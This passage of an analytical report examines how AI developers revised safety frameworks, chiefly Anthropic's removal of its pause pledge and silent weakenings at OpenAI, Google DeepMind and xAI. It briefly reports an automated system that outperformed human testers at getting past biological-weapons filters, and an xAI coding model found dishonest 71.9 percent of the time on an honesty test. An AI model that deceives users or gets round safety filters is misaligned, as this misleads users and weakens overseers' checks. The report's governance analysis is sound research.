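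The two revisions of 2025 were smaller. In version 2.1, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below, saying that dangerous abilities don't come in neat groups. It also added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes. In version 2.2, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the ASL-3 Security Standard, where it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the greater danger of biological misuse came from large numbers of users getting past its filters. That may be correct, but the company relaxed the standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected with ASL-3 safeguards.

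Two of the four revisions came in the eight days before a model release. Anthropic released a model roughly every seven weeks in this period, so a revision on a random date had about a 16 percent chance of falling in such a window. The chance that at least two of four would do so is about 12 percent, which doesn't rule out coincidence. A company also reads its rules most closely when it is about to apply them, and may find real faults then. Even so, a reader who saw only the summary of version 2.2 would still have found the original promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by describing a public commitment "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

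### What version 3.0 put in its place

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For a model that could automate AI research, for instance, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. But it says it "cannot commit to following" its industry recommendations "unilaterally". Its own plans for such a model include ambitious security research and close monitoring of all development activity.

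Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could make a strong safety case, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. Anthropic would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

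The old clause about rivals already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold unsafely. The main change is that when nobody can tell how close rivals are, Anthropic's default is now to go ahead rather than stop.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of clear evidence that an unsafe rival is about to pass the threshold, a 20 percent chance of clear evidence that no rival is close, and a 60 percent chance that the evidence is unclear. The old promise would bind in 80 percent of cases and the new one in 20 percent. The proceeder in the earlier example puts the trigger's probability at 0.6 and would lose 8 by stopping. Its expected loss would be 3.84 under an unbreakable version of the old promise and 0.96 under the new one. With a public benefit of 2, it would refuse the old promise and accept the new one. The new promise therefore reveals less about how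 willing a company is to stop.

Anthropic also promised to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. It said it would acknowledge in them when a model posed significant risks in absolute terms, even if Anthropic added little to the overall risk because rivals had similar models. If rivals' models are a major reason for a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must discuss those models and get approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the board can change the policy after only consulting the Trust, so it could remove this requirement without the Trust's consent.

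Anthropic soon revised the policy again. In version 3.1, released in April, it clarified that its threshold for AI research means doubling the overall rate of AI progress, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. It also stated that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3, and version 3.4 took effect in July.

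### The company's reasons

Anthropic said it made the change because of a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose the ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

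Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, was blunter, telling TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The company had hoped that others would copy its policy and that governments would turn such policies into law. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* quotes the company as saying that parts of this plan had worked but "others have not".

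Anthropic had also found its thresholds hard to measure. When it reviewed the policy's first year, it admitted that one round of tests had finished three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and its tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. By 10 February 2026, it was reporting that it could still place Claude Opus 4.6 below one of its AI research thresholds, but that doing so was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

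Difficulty in measuring is a good reason to change the tests, but it does not by itself explain why Anthropic removed the pause. The company could have kept a promise to stop whenever it lacked a strong argument for safety, which is the standard it now recommends to the industry. Under version 2.0, a model counted as having passed a threshold if Anthropic could not show that it had not. Less conclusive tests therefore made the old rules more likely to constrain the company, so the two reasons it gave are more closely connected than they appear.

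Holden Karnofsky, author of the Carnegie Endowment primer, led Anthropic's work on the new policy. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had pushed for the change for about a year. He argues that some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work. He also argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He concedes that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself "to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

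His account of the warnings fits version 2 better than version 1.0. The 2023 emergency exception concerned a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic had promised to consult governments before using it. A reader in 2023 would have had little reason to expect that competition from other American companies could end the pledge.

### People who relied on the promise

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, making it harder for developers and governments to trust one another. He doesn't think the company should have kept the old policy whatever the consequences, and he thanks it for announcing the change openly and in advance, which he considers far better than quietly editing the text just before a release. But he argues that breaking a promise does harm even when there is a good reason for it, and that a company that intends its commitment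 to depend on what others do should say so plainly at the start.

He also disputes that the change was a natural development of a "living document". The old clause applied when a rival had passed a threshold or was about to, and Anthropic would add little to the risk. He reads version 3.0 as letting Anthropic reach dangerous thresholds first, even if it adds more than a little to the risk, unless others have explicitly committed to hold back. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead partly answers this objection, but only where the evidence of a lead is strong.

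Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but he agrees with dropping the policy. He calls the old version unworkable and says the company should never have published it. He would still hold the company accountable for breaking its promises. In the pledge model, critics who hold a company accountable in this way raise the revision cost for the next promise, whether or not they agree with the decision.

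Mowshowitz gives few details of who relied on the pledge or how. The best evidence that people had reason to rely on it comes from Anthropic's publicity. When Anthropic announced the policy in September 2023, it said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. It then told the British government, in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, that the pause commitment was perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy. Recruits and officials who read these statements could reasonably have given the pledge some weight, even though its text allowed revisions.

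*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow. But the analysis raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without replacing them with anything comparable.

### Four explanations

Anthropic may have dropped the pledge because it came to think that the risk was lower, that the trigger was more likely, or that its own pause would make less difference, or because its aims or decision-makers had changed. The pledge model helps compare these explanations. Suppose a company loses 1.5 units of reputation if it withdraws a promise early and 5 if it breaks the promise after the trigger occurs. The doubter, which puts the trigger's probability at 0.05, expects to lose only 0.25 by leaving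 the promise in place, so it doesn't withdraw. The pauser loses nothing by leaving it in place. The proceeder expects to lose 3, so it withdraws.

A company can also go from keeping the promise to withdrawing it without becoming less afraid of catastrophe. Suppose the careful developer thinks the marginal harm is equally likely to be 12 or 4. If it puts the probability of the trigger at 0.5, it expects to lose 1.25 and keeps the promise. If that probability rises to 0.8, it expects to lose 2 and withdraws the promise.

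**Anthropic may have come to think the risk was lower.** If it had decided that the conditions for a pause were unlikely to be met, it would have had little reason to withdraw the pledge, which was an unpopular move. It might still have withdrawn the pledge if it expected the conditions to be met but thought the harm would be small. In that case, it could have said that its thresholds were too strict, as it had in 2024 when it downgraded the self-replication test. Instead it described the danger as serious and the industry as unprepared. Those statements are evidence against this explanation but don't rule it out, because a company that wanted to hide its lack of concern could have said the same.

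The timing of the removal best fits the explanation that Anthropic came to think the trigger for a pause was more likely to be met. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported that it could barely rule out having crossed one of its thresholds. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the model's possible misaligned goals, but not necessarily a halt to training. The requirements for a later threshold, for dramatically faster AI progress, looked harder to meet because Anthropic expected to need security against theft by states. Anthropic's safety roadmap calls it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". A more likely trigger doesn't explain the removal by itself, though, because a developer willing to pause would still have no reason to withdraw the pledge.

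**Anthropic's own explanation is that it came to think pausing by itself would achieve less.** A version of this reasoning was already in the policy in October 2024, before Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite. Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead is also consistent with this explanation, since a pause would then achieve more. The explanation fits less well with the fact that no rival had yet forced Anthropic to decide whether to keep its pledge, and the old policy already had a clause for that situation.

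**Anthropic's aims or decision-makers may have changed.** Karnofsky arrived after the original promise and led the effort to replace it, but Dario Amodei remained chief executive, and Kaplan, who defended the change, had been there from the start. Aims can also change without the staff changing, since a larger company has more to lose from a pause. A company whose aims had changed in this way would probably cite its rivals as the reason, because that is the most respectable explanation available.

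Outside pressure could also have affected when Anthropic removed the pledge, but it doesn't explain the decision well. The Indian Express notes that on the day of the removal, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until the end of that week to relax Anthropic's restrictions on military use. By then, Karnofsky had been arguing for the change for about a year, and Anthropic dates its first roadmap goals to 19 February, five days before the ultimatum.

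The table gives rough judgements of how probable each part of the record would be under each explanation. The first column of figures is the chance that the company would remove the pledge in a given year. The second is the chance that a removal would come as the tests became inconclusive but before any rival had forced a decision. The third is the chance that the company would then publish a long account of its reasons, calling the danger serious and blaming competition.

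| Explanation | Removal | Timing | Public explanation | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is lower | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| Trigger is likelier | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.112 |
| Own pause changes less | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.140 |
| Aims or decision-makers changed | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.100 |

On these figures, the record is at least twelve times as probable under each of the other explanations as under a fall in perceived risk. If the company might well have been hiding its lack of concern, the last figure in the first row could be 0.6 instead of 0.2. The ratios would then fall to between four and six, which is still clear evidence against a fall in perceived risk.

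The other three explanations are within a factor of 1.4 of one another, and small changes to the guesses would reorder them. They can also all be true. A company that expects to reach the trigger soon and thinks its rivals will go ahead anyway has two reasons to withdraw the pledge, and its growing commercial interests would give it a third. People who took the removal as proof that Anthropic had stopped worrying were probably wrong, but the removal also doesn't show that the company's stated reason was its main one.

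A company's later conduct could help show whether it regrets having to race or has come to prefer it. As with the joint pledges, spending money and staff time on making shared limits work would be better evidence of regret than words. Anthropic has since called for the industry to slow down together and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. These steps are some evidence of regret, although a leading developer might also favour rules that its smaller competitors would struggle to follow.

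### Goals with dates

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. In version 3.0, the company describes these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" against which it will openly grade its progress. It can change the goals at any time, but it logs the changes and keeps the old wording in an archive. For many of the archived goals, it stated how confident it was of success. Anthropic's *Previous goals* and the roadmap's log together show what had happened to five of the original goals by 19 October 2026.

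| Goal set in February 2026 | Target | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Complete by 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | High | Complete on 29 March |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None stated | Complete by 8 July |
| Find ways past its own filters better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Complete on 6 October 2026 |
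| Train and assess Claude systematically against its published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Moderate, high for some parts | Retired on 19 October |

The fourth goal had a clear test. Anthropic had been paying outsiders to find ways past the filters that block help with biological weapons. It built an automated system to do the same job and compared the system's results with theirs in 24 cases, covering eight questions on each of three generations of filter. The system beat the best human entry in 23 cases and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders took weeks or months. Anthropic graded the results itself, but it had said in February what would count as success.

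In the entry on Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company admits that it tested its arguments about the models' alignment less extensively than it had intended. It had also promised to check a representative sample of its training data against the constitution, but stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The company retired the goal 18 days after the target date and is considering which alignment goals are most useful. In July it had already loosened the deadline for updating the public constitution. The deadline now runs from the release or internal use of a model trained on the new text, rather than from the date of the internal change.

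Outsiders can learn a lot when a developer explains a delay, as one of the security projects shows. Anthropic had planned to finish a first study of extremely secure research facilities by 15 May. On 5 May, it moved the deadline to 30 September, saying it wanted to put the staff on more urgent security work. It also said it had become sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible in the next year or two, "when powerful AI may be developed". In October it reported that it had broadly achieved the substance of the goal, including a prototype, but had not focused on matching physical security.

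That entry shows that Anthropic expected powerful AI soon and doubted that isolated networks, one of the strongest protections, would be ready. This doesn't prove that a pause was coming, because the original pledge did not require isolated networks. But it supports the view that Anthropic had begun to expect its models to advance faster than its safeguards.

How much a record of kept goals reveals depends on how hard the goals were and who judged them. Suppose a company that gives safety high priority completes 80 percent of its goals, and one that mainly wants publicity completes half. Four successes out of five would be about 2.6 times as probable for the first company as for the second. If the second company could raise its rate to 75 percent by choosing easy goals or grading itself leniently, the ratio would be only about 1.04. The filter comparison is therefore stronger evidence than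 several entries that amount to starting a project or writing an internal report.

Outsiders can learn more about a company's priorities and the obstacles it has met from a logged goal than from a firm promise, because the company has to report something at every deadline. The pledge to pause gave them no such regular evidence. They learned most from it when Anthropic withdrew it, which suggested that the company saw a real chance of reaching the trigger for a pause and wanting to go ahead anyway. None of the logged goals tests that choice directly, because Anthropic can meet or miss every one of them without delaying a model. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a second essay on the new policy, that "the central principle is trust".

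The goals Anthropic added in October relate more closely to pausing. By 15 December 2026, it aims to publish a proposal on how governments could support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. By 15 January 2027, it will publish options for governments to control the pace of AI development, or explain why not. Anthropic says that automated research could advance too fast for governments or safety measures to keep up. That statement is hard to reconcile with a belief that the risk has fallen, though it is easy to make. The January deadline also falls around the time Anthropic thinks its own systems might begin to automate such research.

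The roadmap passage that forecasts that moment has the same wording in the May and October versions. The October version still lists upholding Claude's constitution among the goals that Anthropic expects to have accomplished by then, although the company had just retired that goal. The forecast may therefore be unchanged because nobody revised the passage, rather than because the company reconsidered the date and kept it.

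Suppose the forecast is right and a model passes the threshold for dramatically faster AI progress in February 2027, five months before Anthropic's main security goal is due. Under version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic would have had to pause training if it lacked the required security, unless it used the clause about rivals. Under version 3.0, it could continue unless it had a clear lead or its competitors had all shown strong safeguards. It would have to publish its reasoning, and in July it would record whether it had met the security goal.

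## Changes to frameworks at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic's public explanation of version 3.0 runs to about 14,000 words, but when Zhu compared the old and new texts for *Silent Revision*, only 28 of the 86 substantive changes were clear from that explanation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have explained their revisions more briefly, and xAI has not explained any of its revisions. Outsiders therefore have to interpret changes that a developer described vaguely or left out.

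### How Zhu counted changes

Seven of the twelve developers with published frameworks had issued more than one version by July 2026, when Zhu's list of versions ends. Zhu traced twelve of their revisions, one commitment at a time. The commitments ranged in strength from "may" to "must". Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a test result. Zhu recorded whether the developer had strengthened, weakened, removed or added the commitment, or moved it to another document. If a change strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others, Zhu counted it as a weakening.

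Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. If so, Zhu classed the change as announced. If the account named the commitment or its general class but gave no direction, the change was partially announced. Microsoft, for instance, went from discussing improvements every six months to every twelve, and described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". If the account gave no hint of the change, Zhu classed it as silent. The xAI revisions form a separate group because there was no account to check.

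Across the eight revisions that had an account, Zhu found that developers failed to announce 252 of 392 material changes clearly, or 64 percent (95 percent confidence interval 59 to 69). Of these, 118 were silent (30 percent of all material changes, interval 26 to 35) and 134 were partially announced. The intervals treat each change as a separate observation, but changes in the same revision have the same authors, so the real uncertainty is larger.

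The totals also depend on how vague changes are distinguished from silent ones. The language model that did the first pass of coding, a version of Claude, later repeated it three times. The repeat runs agreed well with one another but less well with Zhu's own codes. So Zhu re-examined all 249 disputed rows, had fresh copies of the model code them again without seeing the earlier answers, and resolved the remaining disagreements. The share of silent changes fell from 53 percent to 30 percent, while the combined share of vague and silent changes fell only from 67 percent to 64 percent.

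Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 commitments. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was at least 0.92 on whether a change was material and on its direction, but only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced it, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The two models still put the combined share in that sample at 52 and 55 percent, close to Zhu's 58 percent. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the share was 49 percent. Individual codes for announcement are therefore unreliable, but in every check about half or more of the changes had no clear announcement. Nobody has done the same count for another industry, so it's hard to say whether that is unusual.

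### Which way the changes went

Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them (230 of 306, with an interval of 70 to 80 percent). This excludes 173 commitments that developers added. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the share would fall to 48 percent, though an added commitment can be worded as something the developer only "may" do.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Clearly announced |
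|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Beta to version 2 (April 2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 18 of 42 |
| DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 8 of 32 |
| DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 14 of 27 |
| xAI, draft to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account |

Developers did not clearly announce 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so the lack of a clear announcement is weak evidence that a change was a weakening. It would raise the probability from 78 to 82 percent.

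Developers left 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings out of their changelogs. The difference was larger for changes they mentioned without giving the direction, which made up 37 percent of weakenings and 22 percent of strengthenings. Vague changelog entries are therefore worth checking closely for weakened promises.

### OpenAI's escape clause

In its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI said it would deploy only models whose risk was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

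Version 2 also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

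OpenAI announced this clause in the framework's list of changes and in its blog post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The trade press also reported it, including The Decoder in *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. But the exception is broader than the blog post suggests. The post describes a rival that "releases" a dangerous system, while the clause itself applies if a rival might "develop or release" one.

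An announced escape clause lets outsiders know in advance when a promise will lapse. If OpenAI used its clause, outsiders would learn more about the rival than about OpenAI's own fears, as with the clause Karnofsky suggested. They would learn much more if OpenAI lowered its safeguards without meeting the conditions. Two of those conditions, the public acknowledgement and the evidence that its safeguards are still better than the rival's, are fairly easy to check, but OpenAI itself judges the overall risk.

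That judgement matters because other developers have similar provisions. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, with one careless developer at 40 and four careful ones at 90. Each careful developer could drop to 41 and still be more protective than the careless one. Each might reasonably say that its own change added little risk, although together they would have removed most of the protection. Stelling and colleagues found competitor-based standards at Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as well. They report researchers' concerns about this kind of collective weakening, along with the Frontier Model Forum's opposing argument that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage.

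### A footnote that OpenAI left off its list

OpenAI listed twelve changes at the back of version 2. Zhu found that the list omits footnote 6, which concerns models derived from other models. A developer can distil a model (train a smaller one to imitate it), fine-tune it (train it further) or quantise it (store its weights less precisely to save memory). OpenAI writes that if the original was below the High threshold, the new model will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. OpenAI's blog post didn't mention the footnote either.

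The omission may mean very little. A distilled or quantised copy is usually no more capable than the original, so the footnote could have seemed like common sense to OpenAI. The framework still covers distilled models with unexpectedly large gains. Fine-tuning is harder to dismiss because it can add abilities. OpenAI says in the same document that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". A company that believes this should expect more surprises from further training, and it often has to test a model to find them.

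Zhu also found that OpenAI had weakened a promise about outside access without listing the change. In the Beta version, OpenAI said it would continue to enable external research and government access to its model releases. In version 2, outside testing happens only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and testers are available.

OpenAI was more candid about another weakness. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had not yet written that standard, and said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. OpenAI therefore planned to set the terms of its firmest promise shortly before the promise could take effect. In the pledge model, the proceeder could sign such a promise as easily as the pauser, since either could wait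 to see the terms.

### Google DeepMind's reworded threshold

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, as Zhu quotes it, a model reached the first level if it "can or has been used" to substantially accelerate AI progress "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, the model must have "been used" to substantially accelerate progress "from historical rates".

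The missing "2x" was only an example, though it has drawn the most attention. Under Zhu's rules, examples introduced by "e.g." are generally illustrations that don't change a commitment, so removing "2x" might not have counted as a material change on its own. The new baseline could matter more. Suppose AI progress ran at a speed of 1 from 2020 to 2024 and 2 in 2025, and a new model raises it to 3. Progress is then three times as fast as in the old reference period, but only one and a half times as fast as in 2025. Under the new wording, DeepMind could use either comparison.

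DeepMind also removed the word "can". Under the old wording, a model could cross the threshold because of its capabilities, which a developer can test before anyone uses the model. Read literally, the new wording applies only after the acceleration has happened. DeepMind may have had a good reason, since it is difficult to predict from a test how much a model will speed up research. But Anthropic dealt with a similar difficulty in the opposite way in April 2026, when it clarified that its threshold meant a doubling of the overall rate of progress.

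When DeepMind announced version 3.0, it said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu counts the change as partially announced because readers could tell that the definitions had changed, but not that this definition had become less exact.

According to Zhu's figures, DeepMind clearly announced 11 of the 17 strengthenings in its two recent revisions and none of the 23 weakenings. A weakening was therefore 2.8 times as likely as a strengthening to go without a clear announcement. The other developers left 65 percent of weakenings and 59 percent of strengthenings without one, a small difference. Much of the evidence that developers are quieter about weakened promises therefore comes from DeepMind, which made so few strengthenings that its ratio could easily be somewhat higher or lower.

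Stelling and colleagues included version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework in their assessment of twelve frameworks. They measured the frameworks against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave less credit for "may" than for "will". Anthropic came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. DeepMind scored 20 and xAI 16. The researchers marked DeepMind down for changing its statement that safety cases (written arguments that a model is safe enough) "will be updated" to say that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". DeepMind had also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and had begun to allow comparisons with competitors' risks in its deployment decisions.

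They argue that without a changelog and reasons for each change, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or weakened a promise, so they do not conclude that DeepMind had become less careful. A stated reason at least gives outsiders something to test. For instance, if DeepMind had written that nobody could measure a doubling, researchers could have argued about whether that was true.

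DeepMind has also tightened its framework. In version 3.1, strengthenings and additions outnumbered weakenings by 21 to 6. According to METR, version 3.0 covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework five months earlier. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The two companies could have similar views of how likely manipulation is and still disagree about whether it belongs in a framework for catastrophes.

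### Outside testing at xAI

In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework in which it committed to having its safeguards tested by external red teams, outside experts who try to defeat a system's protections. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI dropped this commitment from the finished version that August. It wrote instead that it "may" give vetted outside teams or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. xAI also changed its February promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases to "we may notify".

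The February document was a draft, which companies are expected to revise, so its promises were weaker than those in a finished policy. Zhu also counted ten strengthenings and seven additions in the same revision. However, the draft contained specific capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI removed the thresholds from the August version. It may have decided that it had set them too low, but it also had an obvious reason to remove them because it had just exceeded its own limits.

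xAI explains none of its revisions, so its silence about any single change is uninformative. It would have said nothing whether the change was trivial, embarrassing or an improvement, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An outsider could learn more from OpenAI's omission of a footnote from a list of twelve changes, since OpenAI had to choose what to include. A company that publishes no changelog does reveal that it sees little to gain from explaining itself, but this concerns its relations with the public and only indirectly its view of the risk.

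### Why a developer might leave a change out

A developer may leave a change off its list of changes because it expects criticism. When OpenAI openly dropped persuasion from its framework, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in the headline of their Fortune article, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The footnote on derived models was much less likely to attract a headline, and leaving it off the list reduced the chance further.

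The developer may also think the change is trivial, or the people who write the changelog may not notice it. Zhu suggests that these writers describe the revision as they understood it, theme by theme, and overlook the individual promises that changed under each theme. This fits the evidence that itemised lists help more than long explanations. Microsoft published six items for 21 material changes and left 86 percent of them unclear, while OpenAI published twelve items for 42 and left 57 percent unclear. But the relationship is uncertain because there are only eight revisions to compare.

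When a developer doesn't mention a change, that can even be evidence that it thought the change was trivial. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a company regarded a change as important and unwelcome to the public. The company leaves out 90 percent of trivial changes but only 60 percent of important ones, because it fears that somebody will compare the old and new versions and accuse it of hiding something. An omission should then lower the outsider's estimate from 30 percent to 22. If the company expected nobody to compare the versions, it might leave out 95 percent of important changes, and the estimate would barely move. Groups that monitor these documents therefore not only catch omissions but also make them easier to interpret.

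The company's later actions are usually better evidence than the omission. If OpenAI released a heavily fine-tuned model without new tests and cited footnote 6, outsiders would know that the footnote had mattered. If it kept testing such models, the footnote was probably just editorial cleanup.

### Promises that stayed in the text

A developer can also break a promise without revising it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes several alleged cases found by The Midas Project, a watchdog group that wants stronger outside checks on AI companies.

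In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, it released the coding model Grok Code Fast 1 a week later, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. xAI justified the release by saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts on its own, as coding models often do.

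xAI's own wording gives some support to each side. In the December version, which Zhu quotes, the limit applies to "system deployment", and the sentence makes no exception for coding models. But METR quotes an introductory line in which xAI describes the thresholds as ones that it "may utilize". A company that only says it may use a threshold has left itself a way out, even if the threshold is a precise number.

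The later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison makes sense only if it is the rate of dishonesty. In June 2026, xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria with a margin of security to each "systemic risk". This is the vocabulary of the European code of practice, so xAI may have been adapting its text to the law. With the new wording, outsiders can no longer compare a published score with a published limit.

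The case against Google is weaker. In February 2026, it released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had carried out further safety evaluations and that the results supported the launch.

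Seven days after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and documented it separately. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model, which would make Google's first answer wrong. That is plausible but unproven. If the second answer is accurate, Google ran the evaluations it had promised but didn't publish them before the launch. Stelling and colleagues note that DeepMind's framework contains no commitment to publish evaluation results. Outsiders could therefore be unable to tell whether Google has kept its promises.

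The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex is about the wording of the company's safety framework. In February 2026, it became the first model OpenAI classified as High in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard for safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company said the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also carry out long tasks without human direction. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability.

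*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, had already pointed out that cybersecurity was the only category to trigger safeguards against misalignment. The framework's table of thresholds mentions long-range autonomy when describing the cyber risk, but not when listing the required safeguards. The listed safeguards include protection against misalignment at the High standard for any "large-scale internal deployment". The critics' reading is more natural, though the description of the risk gives OpenAI's reading some support. Because OpenAI decides which reading applies, it could narrow the commitment without changing the text.

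In all three disputes, a company interpreted its promises in its own favour when it had a product to release. In the pledge model, such a company loses almost nothing by revising a promise, so its original promise was weak evidence of its beliefs. The disputes do not show that the companies expected the models to cause harm. xAI could sincerely think that MASK is a poor measure of a coding tool's danger, and OpenAI could think that its other safeguards were enough.

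### Public text and internal practice

A developer's practice can also be better than its published framework suggests. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company might strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying its public document, or do the reverse. For example, DeepMind's three councils may still meet even though the framework no longer names them. xAI, by contrast, released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although it had said in its framework that it would share such results.

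Legal liability is one reason a company's published commitments can differ from its practices. If a promise can create liability, the company has a reason to publish less than it does. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included internal practices that went beyond the law. Anyone following OpenAI's commitments now has to compare two documents, as well as successive versions of each.

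Two rankings of the same companies show how far written frameworks and practice can diverge. Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks and gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, which also looks at what companies do beyond their frameworks, gave DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5.

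## What developers promise when the law enforces it

Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. This offers a rough test of whether developers meant to keep their earlier promises. A company that made a promise only because breaking it carried no penalty should now want to narrow or remove it, while one that meant to keep it can leave it in. The test works only if the fine is large enough to matter and the company has no other reason to rewrite the promise.

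### What California requires

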